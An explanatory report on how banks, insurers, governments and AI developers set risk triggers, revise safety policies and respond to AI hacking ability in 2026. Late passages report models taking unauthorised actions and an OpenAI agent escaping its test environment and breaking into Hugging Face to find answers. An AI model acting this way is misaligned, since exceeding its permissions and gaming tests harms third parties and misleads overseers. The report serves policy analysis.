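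Banking associations say openness will make the tests more accurate and help banks plan their capital. Barr, who cast the only vote against the reforms, said they would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the exercise has become too hollow to set capital requirements. He would instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. One change makes the tests stricter, because banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year and the worse result will count.

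The reform's defenders argue that the old requirement was too volatile and that banks could not properly challenge it, not that recessions have become rarer or milder. If the Federal Reserve is right about the overall level, the reform is not fading. Anyone can check this over the next few years by tracking the severity of the scenarios and the capital they require.

Other limits may loosen at the same time. According to KPMG, regulators were also considering changes to leverage ratios and to the surcharge on the largest banks. Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul* reported that they were still working on a broader overhaul in June 2026. After that month's test, large banks paid shareholders more than in 2019, the previous record year. Berger and Udell had suggested the opposite, that supervisors become tougher with a bank as its last bout of bad loans recedes.

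### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance loosened within a year or two of its tightest point. The broker Howden reported in mid-2024 that prices had fallen 15% from their 2022 peak, although ransomware attacks had risen 18% in the first five months of the year. Howden credited clients' better defences, but it makes money by arranging insurance.

The number of attacks is no evidence that the threat had fallen. Better controls are a plausible reason, but so are insurers' stricter choice of clients and the return of investors' capital.

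The first price cuts can be explained without assuming that insurers had forgotten the earlier losses. If a premium doubled after 2020 and then fell 15%, the client was still paying 70% more than in 2020. With claims at their 2020 level, the loss ratio would have dropped from 73% to 43%, about the average for 2015 to 2019. Further cuts are harder to defend on these figures. Even if claims did not grow, a second 15% cut would raise the ratio to about 51%, and a third would raise it to 59%.

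Relaxing the conditions of cover may weaken clients' security in a way that lowering the price alone does not. An underwriter who wants to keep a client can accept a promise to install multi-factor authentication next year, or restore the full limit for ransomware without asking for better backups. The application form would still contain the same questions, much as banks' stated standards stayed the same while their lending grew. To detect this gradual loosening, an insurer therefore has to count the exceptions its underwriters grant and compare those clients' claims with other clients' claims.

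## Setting the response in advance: thresholds and triggers

Members of Congress first proposed secondary cockpit barriers in 2004, and Congress ordered them in 2018. A trigger avoids this kind of delay by making the decision in advance. The institution chooses an indicator to measure, a threshold value, an action, and a person who must take that action when the indicator crosses the threshold. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes triggers for the spread of robots at work. In one hypothetical example, regulators would review a warehouse operator if its robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while staff hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%.

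For the firm that raises an alarm after any two attacks within four and a half years, a six-month delay while the board agrees on a response adds about 300,000 in expected losses. The board could avoid this delay by ordering the head of security in advance to require a colleague's approval for every remote login as soon as the alarm sounds. The firm would still need 5.5 years on average to recognise a jump in the threat level, and it would also act on its false alarms, which come about 2.7 times a century. With one real jump a century, and a board that would have seen through the false alarms, automatic action saves money only if each false alarm costs less than about 110,000. A temporary approval rule might cost less than that, but a new security system would not.

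Each part of a trigger can fail. The indicator may move too late, or people may adjust it, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did when they changed their assumptions about depositors. Liu therefore wants outsiders to verify the data and governments to revise the thresholds periodically. A threshold can be so low that it causes constant alarms or so high that it never takes effect. The action may be too vague to enforce, or have such serious consequences that nobody will carry it out. The person who must act may also have the power to waive or rewrite the rule.

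### Prompt corrective action

After the American savings and loan crisis, critics blamed regulators for acting too late against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take stricter steps as a bank's capital falls. The table shows the thresholds that applied in the 2008 crisis for the simplest measure, capital as a share of total assets.

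| Category | Capital | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators can also remove managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

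GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the rule had worked from 2006 to September 2010. Of the 569 banks that became undercapitalised, 270 failed, and another 25 banks failed without first crossing the threshold. The rule was therefore triggered before 92% of the failures, but late. All 270 banks cost the deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that had not crossed the threshold. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO found that the rule reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. By the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 banks were still open, adequately capitalised and off the official list of problem banks.

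Capital gives a late warning because it falls only when a bank records a loss. Suppose a bank has 100 billion of assets and 7 billion of capital, and borrowers stop repaying 8 billion of its loans. If the bank will eventually recover half of that money, its true capital is 3 billion, which makes it undercapitalised. Until it records the loss, its accounts still show 7 billion and it stays in the top capital category. Bad loans would have given an earlier signal. At the end of 2007 they made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1% at comparable banks.

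Of the 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median listed bank had been there for 631 days. The law allowed regulators to act before capital ran low, but in many cases they did nothing or waited until the last days before failure. The trigger removed the delay in deciding only once capital fell below the threshold. A joint review by the regulators' inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that officials had applied the rule properly but that its reliance on capital limited what it could achieve.

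An earlier trigger would produce more false alarms. GAO built a model from bad loans, earnings and other indicators. For early 2008, it estimated that banks that later failed without crossing the capital threshold had, on average, about a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. If those estimates were right, a regulator who acted on every bank with a 20% risk would intervene in four that were not about to fail for each one that was. That might be worthwhile for an extra inspection, but not for a closure.

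Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the rule, and GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other measures. Regulators later raised some of the capital thresholds but did not add such a trigger, and Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top category when it failed in 2023. Regulators told GAO that the rule also leads banks to hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and that its 90-day deadline helps state officials resist pressure to keep a hopeless bank open.

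### The countercyclical buffer

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, designed the countercyclical capital buffer in 2010 to act much earlier. Banks build up extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets while lending is booming, and regulators release it in a slump. The indicator is the gap between private debt as a share of national income and its long-run trend. The Committee's guide suggests no buffer when the gap is below 2 percentage points, the full 2.5% when it reaches 10, and a proportionate amount in between, such as 1.25% for a gap of 6 points. National authorities use this as a guide and set the buffer themselves, whereas the American stress capital buffer follows from a calculation.

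Countries have used the countercyclical capital buffer differently. By 2019 Sweden and Hong Kong had raised it to 2.5% and Britain to 1%, while the United States had never set it above zero. When the pandemic began in March 2020, Sweden and Britain cut their buffers to zero at once to help banks keep lending, but American regulators had none to release.

The indicator was part of the problem. Lending before 2008 had grown so fast that it pushed up the long-run trend, and for years afterwards British debt looked low against that trend. The formula therefore suggested no buffer, but the Bank of England raised the buffer on its own judgement. The formula did not call for a buffer in the United States either, and regulators left it at zero in March 2019, with Lael Brainard voting against. Discretion let the Bank of England correct for a poor indicator, but it also let American regulators go through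 good years without building a reserve.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

The US government introduced a five-colour scale of terrorist threat on 12 March 2002, rising from green through blue, yellow and orange to red, and set it initially at yellow. Congressional Research Service (2004) describes the measures that went with each colour, such as training staff and checking buildings for weaknesses at green. Federal departments had to use the scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) reports that states, companies and the public received no specific instructions.

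The scale also lacked a measurable threshold. Officials changed the colour by judging intelligence reports, and the official chronology, *March 12, 2002*, lists the passing of the first anniversary of the attacks among their reasons for returning from orange to yellow in September 2002. Over eight years they changed the colour 17 times and used red once, in August 2006, but never went down to blue or green, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level*. An official who lowers an alert shortly before an attack can expect the blame, but faces no penalty for leaving it at yellow.

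A permanent warning gives people little reason to do anything. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that a 2009 task force found that at best there was "currently indifference" to the colour-coded alert system. The task force proposed making blue the normal level and lowering any raised alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. The system that replaced the colours in 2011 gives each alert an expiry date (Sacramento County, *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*). Because officials must justify extending an alert rather than ending it, alerts are less likely to become permanent.

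### AI developers' thresholds

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have set triggers for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The indicator is a model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause development if it could not put the next set in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

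In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that some models had clearly come close to its thresholds, and that it had applied the safeguards even though it was not sure these models had crossed them. The threshold remained effective because Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to act. Waiting for proof would have taken a long time. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to measure how much its models helped with biological work, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

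Anthropic narrowed what the threshold required eight days before it activated the safeguards. The only insiders whose theft the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded were the most sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 of the policy, issued on 14 May 2025, widened the exclusion to other sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

### Rewriting the policy

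Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. The original policy had required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry provide protection roughly at the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals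 as hard commitments.

Anthropic defended the change partly by saying that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because a model could pass most of the quick tests without anyone knowing whether it would help a real attacker. It also concluded that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone, and cited RAND's judgement that the fifth security level is not currently possible. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

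Critics see the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise broken under commercial pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely hold this view, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In a forum discussion of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that Anthropic had presented its commitment as unconditional, so making it depend on what other companies do was a massive change. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change.

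Better knowledge justifies only part of the rewrite. If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the sensible remedy is a better test or a lower threshold, and neither requires dropping the pause. Anthropic dropped it mainly because stopping alone looked damaging and possibly useless. That may be true. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down unilaterally. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a limit that a company drops once it becomes hard to keep gives little protection when it is needed. The rewrite was at least public, and Anthropic made it before reaching the higher levels. It has also promised to follow its industry recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, so somebody will have to check that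 they are.

Some of the new thresholds have the same weakness as bank capital. The one for automated AI research applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If a year's progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in the effective scale of training, doubled progress would mean an 81-fold increase. By the time a company had measured that, the acceleration would be well under way. To allow for this, the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and it suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

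### OpenAI's top rating

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had two levels. Models rated High needed safeguards before release, and models rated Critical needed them during development as well. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

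OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest danger rating, Critical, for hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports test results that support the rating. The recognition part of the trigger therefore worked. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. This is consistent with a threshold that requires safeguards rather than a permanent halt, but OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough.

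### Delays without a threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause, then slowed its training twice before the end of the year. The first slowdown was a reaction to incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic disclosed these late in July and stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

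On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it was accepting a commercial cost under new scrutiny from investors. But it had only recently chosen the higher standard that the next model had to meet, so the delay was a new decision rather than a response fixed in advance.

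Outsiders cannot easily check such a decision. When StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement in a forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that staff would probably expose a sham pause. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would help answer such questions.

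Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought it slightly too low. Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because Anthropic may lose ground to its rivals during the delay even though research continues and existing models keep helping with it. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to improve security and alignment before training the next model.

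Amodei also announced a measure that works more like a trigger. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The AI Futures Project modelled waiting periods that apply throughout the automation of AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long such a period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

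| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are medians from wide ranges and depend on the model's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day waiting period produces a delay of about 120 days, so even one extra year would require a waiting period of roughly six months.

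## How banks, supervisors and insurers responded to AI hacking ability in 2026

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had tried another way of giving defenders time. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks far better than earlier models could. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase, use it to find and repair flaws. Banks and their supervisors therefore heard about the threat from the company that had built the model, before criminals had used it against them.

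*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) surveys the threat and the official response for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. It describes a test in which a model receives evidence of a known flaw in real software and has to build a working attack. In 898 attempts each, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times, its Mythos Preview 157 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 times. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that more than 99% of all the flaws it had found had not yet been fixed.

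The threat was already growing before April. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker using two commercial AI systems broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took data on up to 195 million people. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. It classed 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Counting from 7 April therefore makes the institutions that responded look faster than they were, though it is convenient because the date is certain.

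### Statements within weeks

| Date in 2026 | Institution | Response | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority | Letter to the industry warning about models such as Mythos | 23 |
| 1 May | US Federal Reserve | Speech asking supervisors to keep up with developments and coordinate | 24 |
| 7 May | International Monetary Fund | Analysis of AI and cyber security in finance | 30 |
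| 15 May | British regulators and Treasury | Joint statement to financial firms | 38 |
| 25 June | European Systemic Risk Board | Warning about risk to the whole financial system, published on 7 July | 79 |
| July | Canada's bank regulator | Bulletin on frontier AI | About 100 |
| 7 July | European Central Bank | Letter to bank chief executives | 91 |
| Around 1 September | Financial Stability Board | Warning that the risk could spread across borders | About 147 |

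The first authorities publicly accepted the change within about a month. By comparison, the FBI took almost two years to warn about targeted ransomware, and insurers took nearly three to raise their prices widely. The faster response in 2026 was probably due more to the kind of evidence available than to any improvement in the institutions. A developer announced what its model could do, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it within a week, so nobody had to wait for a count of attacks.

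The authorities may even have been early by one measure. The institute estimated in July that the best models anyone can download and run without safeguards were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. On that estimate, criminals would have a model comparable to Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Most of the statements came before then, which would be the negative recognition lag that Friedman thought forecasters would rarely achieve. The benefit depends on how much banks did with the extra time.

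American authorities also restricted the models themselves. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive because it was concerned that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. Anthropic then cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, the version for selected defenders. The government later let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5, and it lifted the directive on 1 July after Anthropic added a new safeguard.

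For those 19 days, a European bank in the defenders' programme was without its best tool for finding its own flaws. Soon afterwards, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The report concluded that European institutions cannot assume early access to future models. A limit that one government sets to reduce its own risk can increase the risk to institutions elsewhere.

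The federal response was mostly cooperative towards American banks. An executive order created a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate efforts to find, check and repair flaws across critical infrastructure. It did not require developers to get a licence for their models. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve told Congress on 4 June that the new models had dramatically sped up the discovery of flaws, including in the banking system. She also wanted banks to keep the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suited their business.

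### The European Central Bank's letter

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, so it could do more than warn them. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) called the change "a long-term shift in the threat landscape rather than a temporary phenomenon". A bank that accepts this has no reason to treat its new controls as temporary and drop them after a quiet year.

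The ECB was firmer about some limits than about others. In the main text, Buch wrote that banks "may need" to revisit their tolerance for technology risk. An annex says that banks should review their risk appetite frameworks and update the metrics, tolerance thresholds and controls in them, including those for how often they patch software. The update has to cover both the bank's own use of AI models and its exposure to other people's. Banks also "could consider" whether their wider risk appetite, including their policies on whom to lend to, is still appropriate. Lending is presumably included because a borrower may be unable to repay if hackers halt its business.

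The letter gives no figures for these limits, such as how many days a bank may take to repair a critical flaw or how long a payment system may be down. This leaves room for the differences between banks that write most of their own software and banks that buy it. It also allows a bank to make repairs slightly more often and report that it has done what the ECB asked.

Each bank had until 31 October to file an action plan with measures, deadlines, resources and named responsibilities. In the short term, the plans had to prioritise internet-facing systems, faster repair of security flaws, better detection of intruders, and checks on whether suppliers were ready for more repairs. Longer-term measures included replacing obsolete systems and dividing networks into segments so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences,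 and to rehearse recovery from fast attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws.

Banks also had to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors had already found, some of them in a 2024 cyber stress test. The banks with these weaknesses had not finished implementing the earlier standard when the threat changed again.

The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free banks' technology staff for this work. It also offered to consider, case by case, delaying inspections and the repair of less urgent weaknesses. This was a sensible use of scarce staff, but it meant the ECB would wait five more months for a regular source of information on how banks were managing technology risk.

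### A limit measured in days

A change in the threat can make some tolerances useless, such as the time a bank allows itself to repair software flaws. When a software company publishes a patch to fix a flaw, it also reveals that the flaw exists, and attackers can exploit it at any bank that has not yet installed the patch. Banks have relied on attackers needing time to do this, but the ESRB expects that time to shrink from weeks to hours.

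In an invented example, a bank requires its staff to install critical patches within 14 days, the staff always take the full 14, and there are 20 such patches a year.

| | Before the jump | After it, old limit | After it, new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time attackers need after a patch appears | 21 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Bank's limit for installing a patch | 14 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| Days each flaw is open to attack | 0 | 13 | 1 |
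| Days open to attack in a year, over 20 flaws | 0 | 260 | 20 |

In the middle column the bank meets its limit every time, and a report to its board would show full compliance. A board could avoid this by setting the limit relative to the attackers' speed, for instance by requiring patches in half the time attackers currently take. Somebody would then have to measure that speed and update the figure, just as the firm that accepted a 1% chance of a large loss had to keep its estimate current.

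A shorter limit gives staff less time to test each patch, and a faulty patch can stop a bank's systems. Suppose a properly tested patch causes a serious outage one time in 200 and a rushed one does so one time in 50. A bank that installs 20 critical patches a year would then have an outage every ten years on average under the old limit and every two and a half years under the new one. If AI tools raised the number of critical patches to 200 a year, rushed patches would cause about four outages a year.

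A board that tightens its tolerance for unrepaired flaws must therefore either spend more on testing or tolerate more outages. Crisanto and colleagues report that the IIF, which represents large financial firms, argues for tolerating more outages. It thinks supervisors should see planned downtime for repairs as evidence of responsible security, not as a failure. The ESRB notes, however, that existing regulation requires banks to test and approve changes in a fixed sequence, which can slow down a defence.

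### Old rules, applied faster

Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions, counting the European Union separately from Germany and Spain. They found that authorities were asking firms to meet existing rules on cyber security and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep essential services running through a disruption) faster, rather than writing new rules for AI-assisted attacks. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates British firms' conduct, wrote in a note to their joint statement of 15 May that the statement "is not intended to introduce new expectations".

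The joint statement asked boards to understand the risk well enough to set a direction and to account for it in spending, especially on systems that manufacturers no longer support. It asked firms to fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, and to be ready to do the same for flaws in suppliers' software. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would come at machine speed and scale. Japan's regulator and central bank formally asked financial institutions to take short-term measures.

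This approach nearly removes the decision lag. The ECB could write to banks as soon as it had decided what to ask, much as the TSA could give orders to pipeline operators in 2021 without waiting for a new law.

Supervisors who reuse old rules can also easily overlook changes in what the words mean. A rule may still require "timely" repairs after the meaning of "timely" has changed from weeks to days. Unless the supervisor gives the new meaning as a number, the bank and its inspector may each assume a different one. The closest thing to a number came from CMORG, a group through which British financial firms and authorities cooperate on resilience. In voluntary guidance issued in June, it said it expects repair times to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

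Some authorities changed how they work. Germany's regulator, BaFin, created a division for targeted technology inspections that take far less time than a full review. Hong Kong is developing a new test of banks' ability to recover, and Singapore and Japan set up groups in which banks and officials share information. Crisanto and colleagues also see a need for additional safeguards where firms use AI agents themselves, including records of what each agent does, limits on the systems it can reach, human approval for its most consequential actions, and a reliable way to stop it.

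The BIS and the ESRB disagree on how well existing rules can handle the threat. Crisanto and colleagues call existing international standards a "solid foundation" and want firms to apply them with more urgency. The ESRB describes a lasting rise in risk to the whole system "for which no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists". The difference is partly one of scope. Rules for banks can improve each bank's defences, but many banks depend on the same cloud companies, software suppliers and volunteer-maintained code. If one flaw in shared software lets attackers into fifty banks on the same day, the fact that each bank has met its own limit helps only a little.

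### From requests to repairs

The best figure for how quickly organisations repair known flaws predates the jump in AI hacking ability. According to Verizon data that Crisanto and colleagues cite, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA defined as critical in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The decline suggests that organisations may struggle to handle more flaws. If an organisation can fully repair 26 of 100 flaws a year, and AI tools bring the number of flaws to 300, the same effort repairs fewer than 9%. It would have to repair flaws three times as fast to get back to 26%, and the percentage would not reflect that improvement.

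The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers, reported on 9 November that supervisors were assessing the action plans the ECB had requested from banks to identify areas for improvement. The ECB intended to share good practice with the industry afterwards. At that stage it could see what banks planned to do, but not whether it would work. A bank could file a complete plan without changing its limits, and the ECB's documents do not identify any bank that had adopted a new one.

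Ten days later the ECB published the results of its annual review of banks. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that supervisors had found deficiencies at 92% of banks and given poor scores to nearly three-quarters. The review covered 108 banks (Banca d'Italia, *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico*, 2026). Because the results came only 19 days after the plans were due, they reflect the banks' starting point and years of earlier supervision, and are poor evidence about the response to Mythos Preview. They do suggest that most of these banks had to fix old weaknesses while preparing for a faster threat.

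On the same day, the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements for 2027 would stay broadly stable. A good argument for this is that capital can cover a loss but can't restart a payment system, and spending money on repairs may reduce the danger more than holding it in reserve. But a bank whose lending became riskier would normally face a higher requirement, as American banks do automatically through their stress tests. A supervisor that raises its estimate of cyber losses without raising capital requirements is relying on repairs to reduce the added risk.

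The plans were due 207 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and a week before the end of the period in which the UK institute's estimate implied that freely available models would catch up. Even banks that wrote good plans on time had therefore lost most of the warning period before the supervisor had checked their proposals.

Banks also cannot make many of the repairs themselves, because other companies own the software. A bank that installs every patch in two days is still exposed until the supplier writes it. Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, that authorities faced calls to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Supervisors can ask a bank to put repair times into its contracts, as the ECB did, but a small bank has little bargaining power with a company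 that supplies thousands of others.

### What insurance can pass on

The British joint statement also asked firms to consider whether they had appropriate insurance. Crisanto and colleagues list no official measure directing insurers to change their coverage or prices, so any adjustment would have to come through the market, as it did with ransomware.

Annual policies slow insurers' changes to their terms. If policies renew evenly through the year, an insurer that rewrote its terms on the day of the announcement, 7 April, would still have had about a third of its clients on the old terms in early December. Insurers responded to ransomware only after their own claims rose, and an announcement about a model that criminals do not yet have produces no claims.

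AI-assisted attacks may also affect insurers' coverage limits more than their prices. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a 5 million claim. It expects to pay 50 million a year, and if the attacks are independent, it will pay more than 100 million in fewer than one year in 600. If the claims instead come from shared software, and a single flaw hits 200 clients together once in 20 years, the average is still 50 million a year, but the bad year costs 1 billion. The insurer could protect itself without changing its price by lowering the most it will pay, or by excluding attacks through widely shared software.

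Some underwriters had wanted to reduce cover for clients who leave a serious flaw unrepaired beyond a fixed time. If the bank above kept its outdated 14-day limit and bought a policy that allowed seven days, it would lack full insurance during any repair that ran into a second week, even while within its own tolerance. Banks reviewing their thresholds at the ECB's request could also compare them with the conditions of their insurance.

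Insurers could also be hacked themselves, and they hold a great deal of personal data. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors expects them to base their tolerances for disruption on their risk appetite, and to keep an up-to-date list of their critical services and suppliers.

### Whether the alarm was overstated

Crisanto and colleagues found that large financial institutions' views of the danger ranged from seeing it as a possible threat to the whole system to seeing it as something ordinary risk management could handle.

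Some critics accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to attract attention to its products. By one count, the company used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, compared with 30 times for OpenAI. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in seeming to own a uniquely powerful model, but the count measures only how often it talked about risk. Evidence from outside the company supported its warnings. In the UK institute's expert-level tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%.

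A more substantial objection is that building an attack is only one part of a break-in. Criminals still have to choose a target, get in, stay there and avoid detection, and weak logins and old, unpatched flaws remain leading causes of breaches. The UK institute's early tests left out much of this work. Mythos Preview completed a simulated intrusion into a company network in six of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that such models could attack small, weakly defended systems.

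Later evidence has weakened this objection but not removed it. By December, OpenAI's newer models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network. In July, an OpenAI agent being tested on a set of problems escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers. This showed that the ability carries over to real companies. But OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and supplied a great deal of computing power, and a criminal with an ordinary subscription would have neither advantage. Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

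The ESRB answers the doubters by pointing out that attackers can use a new tool at once, while a bank has to keep its services running, test each change, wait for suppliers and protect old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. It therefore expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term, although defences should improve later.

Much of the dispute depends on how old the flaws are that attackers use. If most break-ins exploit flaws whose patches have been available for months, a bank gains more from clearing its backlog of overdue patches than from a two-day limit on installing new ones. Speed matters more if attackers increasingly use flaws within hours of their becoming known. Verizon's figures show that attackers now get in through software flaws more often than through misused logins, in 31% of breaches compared with 13%, but do not show how old those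 flaws were. Investigators could record the age of the flaw used in each breach, and supervisors could collect the data.

Most of what the authorities asked for is useful even if the doubters are right, because ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses. In the Mexican breaches, standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have closed many of the gaps. If the alarm is false, the harm comes from the other work banks delayed to respond to it, including repairs in less urgent areas that the ECB let them postpone.

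## What past adjustment predicts for fast jumps in AI capability

By December 2026 the ECB was assessing its banks' plans for defending against AI-assisted attacks, but nobody knew how long the banks would take to carry out those plans. The time that earlier adjustments took can serve as a starting forecast. Forecasters call a set of similar past events a *reference class*, and look at how those events turned out before considering what is different about the new one. They do this because people who plan from the details of their own project usually expect to finish too soon.

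### The lags side by side

| Change in threat, and the response | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Implementation lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings from 1968: searches of every passenger | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years | 1 month | 5 years |
| Mortgage losses from mid-2007: buffer for 19 American bank groups | 15 months | 7 months | 6 months | 28 months |
| Attacks of September 2001: explosives checks on all bags | None | 2.3 months | 13.4 months | 15.6 months |
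| Targeted ransomware from early 2018: insurers' new terms | 2 to 3 years | A few months | About a year | 3 to 4 years |
| Targeted ransomware from early 2018: first order to pipeline operators | 21 months | 19 months | 1 month | 41 months |
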